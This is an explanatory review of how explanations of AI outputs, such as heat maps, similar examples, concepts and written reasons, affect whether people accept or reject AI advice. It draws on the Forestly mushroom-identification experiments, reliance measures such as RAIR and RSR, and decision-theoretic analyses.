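# How explanations that reassure, mislead or debunk change what people decide with AI advice

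## What an explanation shows, and how it can reassure, mislead or debunk

Explainable AI (XAI) methods show people something about why an AI model gave a particular output. The output may be a diagnosis, a credit score or the name of a species, and a person usually makes the final decision. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) gives bail hearings, the screening of child-abuse reports and the moderation of violent content as examples of work where people decide this way and mistakes have serious consequences. In each, someone has to decide which outputs to accept and which to overrule, and the explanation is supposed to help.

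The death cap can look much like the edible parasol mushroom to an untrained eye, and about 30 grams of death cap are fatal. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes a series of experiments for which computer scientists and psychologists at Johannes Kepler University Linz built Forestly, a fictitious app that identifies mushrooms from photographs. Its predictions came from a real image classifier, a ResNet-50 neural network, which is a far narrower kind of model than a current chatbot. One version of the app listed the most likely species with percentages and an overall edibility score, but gave no explanation, which researchers call AI-only support. The other version added a coloured overlay marking the areas of the photograph that had most affected the prediction, and some pictures of known mushrooms that the model treated as similar.

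### What each kind of explanation can reveal

The overlay in Forestly is an attribution map, which marks the parts of an input that most affected the output. The Linz group used Grad-CAM, which computes the map from signals inside the network. For text, methods such as LIME and SHAP similarly highlight words. Attribution maps are good at exposing one kind of error. If the map highlights the leaves behind the mushroom, the prediction probably rests on the wrong thing. A map that highlights the cap is much less informative, because it doesn't show whether the cap's colour, shape or scales mattered, or whether they were good evidence for the species. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, add that attributions often leave out interactions between features. A ring on the stem may mean one thing alone and another together with a cup-shaped sheath at the base, and a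 map that gives each area its own weight cannot show this.

Example-based explanations show known cases that the model treats as similar to the current one. Users can check these by eye without knowing how a neural network works, and will notice if the "similar" mushrooms look nothing like the one they photographed. But the pictures don't show which features the model used to match them. They are also weakest as evidence when a mistake is most dangerous, because a model that confuses a death cap with an edible parasol may well show parasols that resemble the death cap.

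A concept-based explanation names human-readable features that the model appears to have detected, such as a ring on the stem or scales on the cap. The Linz group made one for a later version of Forestly, inspired by network dissection, which matches parts of a network to labelled concepts. This kind of explanation most resembles the reasoning in a field guide, and a user who knows that death caps also have rings can dispute it. But the designers choose the vocabulary in advance, so the explanation cannot include a feature that nobody labelled, even if that feature drove the prediction.

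Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For a refused loan, the change might be a higher income or a smaller sum. Such an explanation shows where the output changes and may give the applicant something to act on, but it does not justify why the output changes there. Some systems generate several counterfactuals at once, and Bove and colleagues warn that these can suggest contradictory actions.

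Written reasons are the most flexible kind of explanation, because they can include anything the other kinds show and add general knowledge about mushrooms, loans or lungs. But a fluent paragraph may not describe what the model computed, and readers may not notice. According to Bove and colleagues, there is often no guarantee that an explanation obtained by prompting a language model describes the model's computation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible long explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

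Two explanations of the same output can also differ even when neither contains a mistake. LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions, so they may rank the same words differently, and methods that use random sampling may explain the same input differently each time they run. Whoever supplies the explanation therefore has some freedom to choose the one that suits them. Bove and colleagues consider this a real risk when the supplier's interests differ from the user's. It is safer to treat any explanation as one selective view of the model than as *the* reason for the output.

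### Reassuring and concerning explanations

While choosing photographs for their experiments, the Linz group reviewed hundreds of classifications and noticed that some explanations made the prediction look sensible, while others suggested that something was wrong. They called the first kind reassuring and the second concerning. Either kind can accompany a correct or an incorrect prediction, so there are four possible cases.

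| Output | Explanation | Effect on the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Reassuring | Supports a correct acceptance | The app recognises a parasol, and the similar pictures are plainly parasols. The user keeps it. |
| Correct | Concerning | Misleading: pushes towards underreliance, the rejection of correct advice | The app recognises a parasol, but the heat map covers moss and leaves. The user throws a good mushroom away. |
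| Wrong | Reassuring | Misleading: pushes towards overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice | The app labels a death cap as a parasol, and the heat map sits neatly on cap and stem. The user keeps it. |
| Wrong | Concerning | Debunking: helps the user reject the output | The app labels a death cap as a parasol, but the similar pictures show several species that look unlike it. The user leaves it. |

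The user sees the explanation but does not know whether the output is correct, so persuasiveness is a poor design goal. Making every explanation more convincing leads people to accept more outputs, which helps when the app is right and is dangerous when it is wrong. Users need concerning explanations to appear mainly beside wrong outputs. False reassurance is also more harmful than false doubt, at least for mushroom foragers, who could eat a poisonous mushroom in the first case but would only throw away an edible parasol in the second.

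*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) tested heat maps, similar pictures and concepts on 501 people. The Linz group expected explanations to help most when a reassuring one accompanied a correct prediction and a concerning one accompanied a wrong prediction, and the results roughly matched. But the researchers decided which explanations were reassuring and which were concerning. A participant who knows little about mushrooms may see nothing odd in a heat map that worried the researchers, so the labels describe how the researchers expected people to react, which may differ from how each participant felt.

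Bove and colleagues call an explanation misleading whenever the prediction is wrong or the explanation does not match the model. By that definition, an explanation that alerts someone to a death cap would count as misleading because the prediction beside it was wrong. For studying decisions, it is more useful to reserve the word for explanations that push people towards the wrong choice.

### Faithful, true and helpful

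Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model computed. Truth is a separate matter and depends on whether, for example, the mushroom has scales on its cap and scales are evidence for a parasol. An explanation with false content is incorrect, regardless of its effect on the user. Whether an explanation moves the user towards the right decision depends on more than its faithfulness and truth.

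The app might label a death cap as a parasol because the network relied on the ring around the stem and the pale gills, which both species have. A heat map highlighting the ring and gills would be faithful, and its content would also be true, since the mushroom has both features. A user who saw that the prediction came from the mushroom and not the background might feel reassured and cook it.

Suppose the app correctly labels another death cap as poisonous, but the network relied on the surrounding oak leaves, because many death caps in its training photographs grew under oaks. A language model attached to the app writes that the cup-shaped sheath at the base of the stem is typical of a death cap. This is true of death caps but wrong as an account of what the network computed. The user, who had been inclined to keep the mushroom, finds the sheath and throws the mushroom away, so an unfaithful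 explanation has led to the right decision.

An explanation can help by accident. A defective method that colours random patches of a photograph will sometimes make people doubt a wrong output, but it will also make them doubt correct ones, so nobody could rely on it.

Experiments suggest that an explanation's effect on people doesn't depend only on whether it is true. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations in a clinical setting, reports that correct explanations misled users into agreeing with the AI when its advice was wrong. For example, an accurate description of a shadow on a scan might make the wrong diagnosis more believable. Explanations also did harm when the advice was correct but the explanation contained a lot of incorrect information. They improved performance when their correctness matched that of the advice. Making explanations more accurate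 without reducing the model's errors can therefore make those errors harder to catch. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

Bove and colleagues argue that developers should check faithfulness first, since doing so requires no users. That order is sensible, but Bove and colleagues also count gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, as faithful by design because a formula defines the result. This is a weak sense of "faithful", since a map can follow its formula exactly and still not answer the question the person with the basket is asking.

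### Measuring what people do with advice

The most obvious measure is decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Researchers also count overreliance and underreliance, often from the final decision alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that such a count doesn't separate people who were influenced by the advice from people who already agreed with it. For example, someone who already believed that a death cap was edible, and then sees an app label it edible, would be counted as overreliant even though the advice did not change their mind.

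Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask each person to decide, look at the advice, and then decide again. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight sequences. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, sets out how the older and newer counts classify these sequences.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Older count | Schemmer and colleagues |
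|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Left out |
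| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out |

Only the sequences in which the first decision and the advice disagree remain, and two ratios summarise them:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the person was at first wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person was at first right and the AI was wrong.

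Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Suppose a mushroom picker disagrees with the app 60 times. In 40 of these cases the app is right, and the picker switches to its answer 30 times, so RAIR is 30/40 = 0.75. In the other 20 the picker is right, and rejects the app's advice 8 times, so RSR is 8/20 = 0.40. This picker usually accepts correction but is also easy to mislead, because they gave up a correct judgement 12 times out of 20.

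The same figures show whether the picker adds anything to the app. Schemmer and colleagues derive a condition for a person with AI advice to beat the AI alone, assuming that nothing changes in the cases where the two agree at the outset. The correct decisions that the person keeps (RSR times the number of cases in which only the person was right) must outnumber the correct advice that the person rejects (1 − RAIR, times the number of cases in which only the AI was right). The picker keeps 0.40 × 20 = 8 correct decisions and rejects correct advice in 0.25 × 40 = 10 cases. With the app, the picker is right in 38 of the 60 disputed cases, which is fewer than the app alone (40) but far more than the picker unaided (20).

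The two ratios leave out cases where the person and the app initially agree. Suppose a picker and an app both mistake a death cap for a parasol, and a strange heat map makes the picker reconsider. Debunking is most valuable in cases like this, but neither ratio includes them. The ratios also exclude cases where a concerning explanation talks someone out of a correct answer that the app had just confirmed. Schemmer and colleagues regard a final answer that differs from both the person's first decision and the advice as collaboration more than reliance, which is a defensible definition. But a study of explanations then needs to report accuracy alongside the two ratios.

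### What average accuracy and trust ratings hide

Accuracy alone is not enough either. With a different explanation that arouses more suspicion, the same picker switches to correct advice in only 22 of the 40 cases (RAIR 0.55) but refuses wrong advice in 16 of the 20 (RSR 0.80). The total is still 38 correct decisions out of 60, but the picker now abandons a correct judgement because of the app's advice 4 times instead of 12. If those judgements concerned poisonous mushrooms, that drop would matter more than the unchanged accuracy.

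Real experiments have produced such opposite movements. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was between 0.3 and 32.9 percent higher with explanations that included examples than with feature-based ones, which mark the influential parts of the input. RSR was between 1.0 and 24.6 percent lower with examples than with no explanation. These intervals are wide, so the size of either effect is uncertain, but the directions are clearer. Examples helped people accept good advice and made them worse at resisting bad advice.

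An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows a milder version of the problem. They asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, a simpler, older kind of classifier. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right half the time. For one group, LIME also highlighted the words that had most affected the classifier's output. RAIR was 29.59 percent without the highlighting and 38.87 percent with it, a difference right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. RSR hardly differed (71.87 and 69.45 percent). Final accuracy was 53.94 percent in one group and 56.30 percent in the other, which was not a significant difference. The effect on accuracy appeared only when the researchers compared people's final answers with their first ones. After seeing the advice, people with highlighting improved by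 2.45 percentage points, while those without it got worse by 1.56.

Combined scores for appropriate reliance can mislead in a similar way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers have reported reliance on good and bad advice separately, as a sum, as a ratio or as a pair of coordinates. A sum can rise just because people follow the AI more often and the AI is usually right. Separate figures matter in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode incorrect advice in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and there was no evidence that the explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

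Self-reported trust is even further removed from the decision, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. A client may follow a bank adviser they do not trust because the advice still looks like the best option. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was almost identical in the two groups, 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, although RAIR differed. Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so higher trust went with better reliance on one measure and worse reliance on the other. The Linz group repeated their mushroom experiment at an art festival in 2021. Visitors with explanations made better decisions, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reports no significant effect on trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026),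 people's stated reliance on the system accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations. Such questionnaires provide some information about reliance, but they cannot replace a record of which advice people accepted and whether it was correct.

That record is harder to collect outside an experiment. RAIR and RSR require a first decision, and asking for one changes the task, because people may hold on to an answer they have already given. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered RAIR in their study, and they cite evidence that deciding alone first reduces overreliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used such a multi-step procedure and 20 tested novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers. A radiologist who opens a scan with the AI's mark already on it has no earlier decision to hold on to, and may be easier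 to reassure than the experiments suggest.

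## When reacting to an explanation improves a decision, in theory

Being easily reassured by explanations is a fault only if reassuring explanations often accompany wrong outputs. A user who cannot tell whether an output is correct can still use whether its explanation looks suspect as a signal. The signal's value depends on how often explanations look suspect when the output is wrong and how often they look suspect when it is correct.

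### How reliable a concerning explanation has to be

Suppose an app sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and three numbers describe it:

- p = the share of its outputs that are correct.
- d = the share of its wrong outputs that come with a concerning explanation.
- f = the share of its correct outputs that come with a concerning explanation.

A user who always follows the app is right in a share p of cases. Another user follows the app when the explanation is reassuring and takes the opposite answer when it is concerning. If f is the share of correct outputs with concerning explanations, and d is the share of wrong outputs with concerning explanations, this second user is right in p(1 − f) of cases by following the app and, because there are only two answers, in another (1 − p)d by rejecting its errors. The total is p + (1 − p)d − pf, so reacting to the explanation beats always following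 the app only if (1 − p)d is greater than pf.

Suppose an app with p = 0.8 and f = 0.1 assesses 100 mushrooms. The app is right about 80 of them, and 8 of those come with a concerning explanation. If d = 0.6, 12 of the 20 errors also come with one. The user gains 12 correct decisions, loses 8 and ends with 84% correct. If d = 0.2, the user gains 4, loses 8 and ends with 76%, which is worse than the 80% from always following the app.

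Even with d = 0.2, a wrong output is twice as likely as a correct one to come with a concerning explanation. Seeing such an explanation should make the user more suspicious, since it raises the chance of an error from 20% to 33%. But the output is still twice as likely to be right as wrong, so this added suspicion doesn't justify rejecting it.

Debunking gets harder to do well as models improve. At p = 0.8, d must be more than 4 times f. At p = 0.95, it must be more than 19 times f, which is impossible if f stays at 0.1. Even a method that flagged every error would have to flag fewer than 1 in 19 correct outputs.

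Instead of overruling the app, the user could take the mushrooms with concerning explanations to an expert. With d = 0.2, there are 12 of these. If the expert is always right, this corrects 4 errors and loses no correct answers, so the user gets 84% right with the same weak explanations. When there are more than two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong one must still find the right one. If they manage this only half the time, the d needed to break even in the example doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

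### When one mistake is worse than another

Counting correct decisions gives every mistake the same weight, but picking a poisonous mushroom is worse than leaving an edible one. Let B be the gain from picking an edible mushroom, C the loss from picking a poisonous one, and let leaving a mushroom in the ground be worth zero. If q is the probability that the mushroom is edible, picking it is worth qB − (1 − q)C on average. This is positive only if q exceeds C/(C + B). If C is 999 times B, a forager should pick the mushroom only if they are more than 99.9% sure it is edible.

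Suppose the app labels a mushroom edible, and the figures p = 0.8, f = 0.1 and d = 0.6 hold for mushrooms with that label. Among 100 of them, 80 come with a reassuring explanation, and 72 of those are edible and 8 poisonous. A reassuring explanation therefore raises the probability that the mushroom is edible from 80% to 90%, which is still far too low to justify eating it. With an app that is right 95% of the time, the same explanation would raise the probability to about 97.7%, which is also too low. The forager should leave the mushroom however the heat map looks, so the explanation has no value for this decision.

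The threshold can also be low. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, describe a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if it was unnecessary. Not doing one is worth some value in between, and the physician should order a biopsy when the probability of disease is above that value. If the value is 0.1, a 15% risk justifies a biopsy, even though an AI that predicts "no disease" is probably right. Most of those biopsies will find nothing, so a researcher who judged each decision only by its outcome would record underreliance on the AI.

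Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, want researchers to compare people's decisions with the best ones they could have made from the information they had. This comparison is fair only if participants knew how the researchers would score them and had some idea how often each outcome occurred. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 claimed to find flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Participants in the other 29 may well have decided badly, but it is hard to tell without knowing what they were trying to achieve.

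### What a perfectly rational user could gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman start from an ideal user who knows how photographs, predictions and true answers are related, updates correctly on what they see and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. They prove that an explanation adds nothing for this user if it comes only from the input and the prediction, and the user already has both. A heat map, for example, can only rearrange or discard information already in the photograph.

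Explanations still raised accuracy from 80% to 84% in the example because a real forager, unlike the ideal user, does not know how to extract everything relevant from the photograph and can use the heat map as a shortcut. Anyone who expects such explanations to help is assuming that people miss something in the information they already have.

The ideal user is still useful for setting a limit on how much any explanation can improve performance. Guo and colleagues calculate this limit as the difference between the best possible performance with all the information and the best possible with none. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, and a value of 0.5 for not doing a biopsy, they put the difference at about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the performance without information. They then calculated how much four kinds of explanation for a radiology model revealed on their own. Similar past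 cases revealed more than LIME or SHAP, but every method fell far short of the limit, so a physician would still have to read the X-ray.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use an earlier version of this approach in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They consider an ideal user who can only choose between a person's own answer and the AI's. This lets them distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely overall from the loss caused by following it on the wrong occasions. They reanalysed an online experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI too often, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either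 kind of loss. To help in such a case, an explanation has to widen the gap between d and f. Making people generally more or less trusting would achieve little.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have done only slightly better than someone who always followed it. Such an experiment provides little evidence on whether explanations can help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

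### The knowledge that makes an explanation look wrong

Viewers use their knowledge of mushrooms to judge whether a heat map looks strange, so d and f depend on the user as much as on the method. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) formalize this as a theorem in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. An explanation that comes only from the model can help people predict what the model will do. But once people can see the output, such an explanation cannot help them tell whether the output is wrong unless they also know something about the task.

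Chen and colleagues imagine an alien sorting news articles by topic without understanding any human language. If the AI highlights "basketball" and labels an article as sport, the alien learns how the AI behaves but not whether the label is right. The alien has no reason to find one highlighted word more suspicious than another, so d equals f in the signal model. Reacting to the explanation then lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

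People who know something about the subject can judge an explanation on relevance and on mechanism. A heat map that highlights the moss beside a mushroom is irrelevant. An explanation that counts a cup-shaped sheath at the base as a sign of an edible parasol mushroom gets the mechanism wrong, because the sheath is a mark of the death cap. But the user's knowledge can be wrong too. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was good evidence of a fake. Crowd workers had written the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city but not the street. A reader who doesn't know this will probably find the highlighted word irrelevant and reject a correct output.

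Chen and colleagues tested the role of such beliefs with 242 people online. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 from the person's age and education. The researchers constructed the model's outputs and explanations to fit or violate common beliefs. For 106 participants, they replaced the labels "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real labels, so people without relevant knowledge were more likely to go along with the AI.

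The clearest test of the explanations involved 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income. When the output matched what they would have guessed, they agreed with it 90.71% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% if it highlighted age. When the output contradicted their beliefs, agreement fell to 25.00% with one explanation and 22.14% with another. Whether people already found the output plausible affected agreement far more than the explanation did. Because the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, it shows that beliefs shape people's reactions but not that those reactions improved their decisions.

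One remedy is to put information about the model's errors into the explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest telling users, for example, that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature, so that they don't have to guess what the highlighted word implies. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests a related approach, a modified version of SHAP that uses past human decisions and true outcomes to show which features affect how much the prediction could add to what people already take into account. In a crowdsourced experiment, showing it beside ordinary SHAP reduced errors more, relative to people working alone, than showing only ordinary SHAP or no explanation.

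### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose a stricter test, arguing that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds. If it labels a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to learn that the writer hated the film.

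Fok and Weld use a maze as their model case. Finding a path through it takes a long search, but following a path already drawn is quick. Many problems in computer science are likewise slow to solve but quick to check. When an explanation makes an answer this easy to check, a person can benefit even from a very poor AI. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies only 10% of images correctly, but whose explanations always let a person tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% by accepting the correct outputs and solving the rest unaided.

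Checks often settle a question in only one direction, though. If a drawn path runs through a wall, the AI has not found a way out, but one may still exist. A forager who digs up a mushroom labelled a parasol and finds a cup-shaped sheath can reject the label, but finding no sheath does not prove the mushroom safe.

Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision, so an unfaithful reason can still be useful if it directs the forager to the sheath. Most heat maps and highlighted words don't let people verify the advice in this way. They can expose an absurd error, such as a lung-cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think this is rare because models can also err for plausible reasons.

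Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In all 5 cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either alone. This happened in only 3 of the other 24 cases, and in those 3 it also happened without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known, which could have made them more likely to judge an explanation verifiable if it had worked. Beating both the person and the AI is also a demanding standard, and an explanation can improve decisions without meeting it.

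### The cost of checking

People who can check an answer may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to accept an output unchecked by weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simple version of this idea, checking is worthwhile if the probability of an error times the loss it would cause exceeds the effort of checking. At p = 0.8, checking makes sense if the effort is less than a fifth of that loss. After the reassuring explanation in the earlier example, the limit falls to a tenth. Lowering the limit is sensible if the user knows how often wrong outputs also look sound, but dangerous otherwise.

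Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five online experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Its explanation was a path to that exit, and the path went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

- **Harder mazes.** Highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 × 10 squares) or, contrary to the researchers' prediction, in medium ones (25 × 25). In large mazes (50 × 50), it reduced overreliance and also raised accuracy.
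- **Harder explanations.** Some participants got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"). They accepted more wrong answers than those with a highlighted path, and about as many as people without an explanation.
- **More obvious errors.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher pay.** Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent.
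- **The price of help.** Given the option to give up part of a 100-credit reward for an explanation, people gave up about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

These results are good evidence that people adjust their effort to how hard it is and how much they gain from it. But the mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations. Every path to a wrong exit crossed a wall and no path to a correct exit did, so for anyone who followed the whole path, d was 1 and f was 0. Some participants might not bother to check the path, but those who checked it carefully could not be misled, whereas a heat map of a mushroom can mislead even someone who studies it carefully.

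### Where the accounts disagree

The four accounts lead to different expectations about the same explanation.

| Account | Reassuring, correct output | Misleading | Debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational user | No gain, because the user already has the information | No harm, because the user gives the explanation the weight it deserves | No gain, because the user would have doubted the output anyway |
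| Human knowledge | Raises agreement if it fits the user's beliefs | Succeeds when a wrong output has a reason the user believes, or a correct output has one they don't | Works if the user knows what is wrong with the reason |
| Verifiability | Saves time if the user can confirm the answer | Succeeds when the explanation offers no way to check | Works if the check exposes the error, but the user may still have to find the answer |
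| Cost of checking | Helps most if the problem is hard and the check easy | Succeeds when checking seems to cost more than it is worth | Works if the error is easy to see or the stakes justify looking |

In the maze experiments, written directions let people check the answer completely but still made no difference, which counts against treating verifiability as a yes-or-no property. Fok and Weld can allow for this because they treat verifiability as a matter of degree that also depends on presentation, but this makes their account similar to that of Vasconcelos and colleagues. The income experiment poses a different problem for both accounts. Nobody can verify a stranger's income from a highlighted word, yet changing that word shifted agreement by about 7 percentage points. People evidently react to explanations that give them nothing to check, and Chen and colleagues explain this best.

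The accounts also differ on whether higher stakes should reduce overreliance. If overreliance is mainly a matter of effort, people should catch more errors when more is at stake, as they did in the mazes. If they don't know enough to judge the explanation, or have no way to check the answer, more effort won't help. For example, a forager who has picked a death cap has every reason to look carefully, but may still see nothing wrong with the heat map. Paying people more to judge hotel reviews with highlighted words would be a useful test, since the reviews resemble real advice more closely than a maze does.

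## Three explanation methods compared on the same mushroom identifications

A suspicious-looking explanation protects a forager only if it tends to appear beside errors and the forager can see that something is wrong with it. The Linz group ran three experiments with the Forestly app, using data from 1,239 people in all. The first two compared a version of the app that showed both a heat map and similar pictures with a version that showed neither. The last tested each method on a separate group of users and added concepts as a third method.

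### The screen without an explanation

Participants had to imagine collecting mushrooms for a stew. For each photograph, they said whether the mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it. The researchers asked both questions because they thought people might be more careful about picking a mushroom than about judging it. All the species had known look-alikes. After each mushroom, participants in the first study also rated how much they trusted the app.

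The species percentages that every version of Forestly showed came from dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of a neural network's units. Engineers mostly use dropout during training, but the Linz group also left it on while the app classified a photograph, so the same photograph can give different answers on different runs. If 100 runs gave parasol 70 times, death cap 20 times and another edible species 10 times, the app could list them as 70%, 20% and 10%.

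The app showed beside each species whether it is edible, so nobody had to know beforehand that a death cap is poisonous. A simple way to calculate the overall edibility score is to add the percentages of the edible species, which gives 80% in the example.

The control group therefore had much more information than a label alone. A ranking split between an edible species and a deadly one already gives the user a reason to leave the mushroom alone. The experiments measured what explanations add to such a ranking, which is a harder test than comparing them with a label alone, and probably a more realistic one. Explanations can add the most when the app is confident and wrong. They may add little when a blurred photograph produces both a split ranking and a strange set of similar pictures, because the user gets the same warning twice.

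### An explanation and a lesson, tested separately

*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) reports the first online study, with 410 participants divided among four groups. One group got a short lesson on how the AI worked in general, another got explanations of its individual predictions, a third got both, and the last got neither. This design let the researchers test the effects of the explanations and the lesson in one experiment, by comparing everyone who got each with everyone who didn't.

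People who saw explanations made significantly more correct decisions, and their trust better matched whether the app was right. The lesson had no significant effect on performance. This fits the signal model, because a lesson about the app is the same for every photograph and cannot by itself help people tell a correct output from a wrong one. It could still have taught people to read the heat maps, but the study found no sign that this helped. But it tested only one lesson, and a longer or more practical one might do better.

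Leichtmann and colleagues also expected participants' knowledge of mushrooms and AI to affect their performance, but neither did. They had measured each with a separate test before the mushroom task, using questions that ranged from easy to very hard. Mycologists from Austria and Germany helped write the mushroom test.

That result is hard to reconcile with the theory of Chen and colleagues that people need knowledge of the task to see what is wrong with an explanation. Perhaps comparing two mushrooms by eye takes no mycology, so everyone already knew enough to use the similar pictures. Or the general sample may have included too few people who could dispute a subtle error for the study to show what expertise can do. A follow-up with experienced foragers would help decide between these possibilities.

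### The same hunt at an art festival

The replication took place in an artificial indoor forest at the Ars Electronica Festival in Linz, with potted ferns, large branches, recorded birdsong and the smell of fir. Ars Electronica presented the installation as a way to learn which explanations different groups of people understand. Visitors searched for model mushrooms and scanned the codes on them with a tablet, which then showed the photograph and Forestly's prediction. The replication left out the lesson because it had not worked online.

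Over three days 466 people came, and the researchers used data from 328 of them. They left out people who had played together, such as parents with children, and some visitors ran out of time before finishing. Leichtmann and colleagues report that visitors who saw explanations again did better at judging edibility and at deciding what to pick. The improvement in trust did not replicate, nor did some results on how people rated the app.

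The result held with a different crowd at a noisy, distracting festival, so it is unlikely to have been a fluke of one online sample. This is much weaker evidence that it would hold for other mushrooms, because the festival game used the same classifier, the same two versions of the screen and ten mushrooms from the original set. Those ten were the ones on which answers had varied most in a pilot study. Choosing them saved time, but it also left the most room for an explanation to change someone's mind. The benefit would probably be smaller with mushrooms that nearly everyone judges correctly unaided.

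After talking informally with visitors, the researchers got the impression that most had trouble understanding the heat map and had looked mainly at the similar pictures. These conversations are weak evidence, but they raised a problem with both studies, which combined two explanation methods in one interface and so could not separate their effects.

### How one classifier produces three explanations

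All three methods start from the same numbers inside the network. A ResNet-50 with the standard input of 224 × 224 pixels converts a photograph into 2,048 grids of 7 × 7 numbers. Each grid holds the responses of one learned detector at 49 places in the photograph. The network averages each grid, which gives a list of 2,048 numbers. To score a species, it multiplies each number by that species' weight for it, then adds up the results and a constant. Grad-CAM uses the grids and the scores, the nearest-neighbour method uses the list, and network dissection tries to identify what individual grids detect.

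**Grad-CAM.** The method first works out how much the score for a species would change if a detector responded slightly more strongly. Let y be that score and A(k, i, j) the response of detector k at row i and column j. The importance of detector k is the average of these effects over all 49 places:

α(k) = (1/49) × Σ ∂y/∂A(k, i, j), summed over all i and j

The heat at each place is then the sum of all the responses there, weighted by importance, with negative totals set to zero:

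heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ α(k) × A(k, i, j)), summed over all k

Software stretches this small grid over the photograph and colours it. A toy network with two detectors and four places shows the arithmetic. One detector responds to scaly texture and has a weight of 2 for the parasol, and the other responds to leaf litter and has a weight of −1. The network averages over the four places, so a response at any one place counts for a quarter of the detector's weight. The importances are therefore 0.5 and −0.25.

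| Place | Scaly texture | Leaf litter | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stem | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ground | 0 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |

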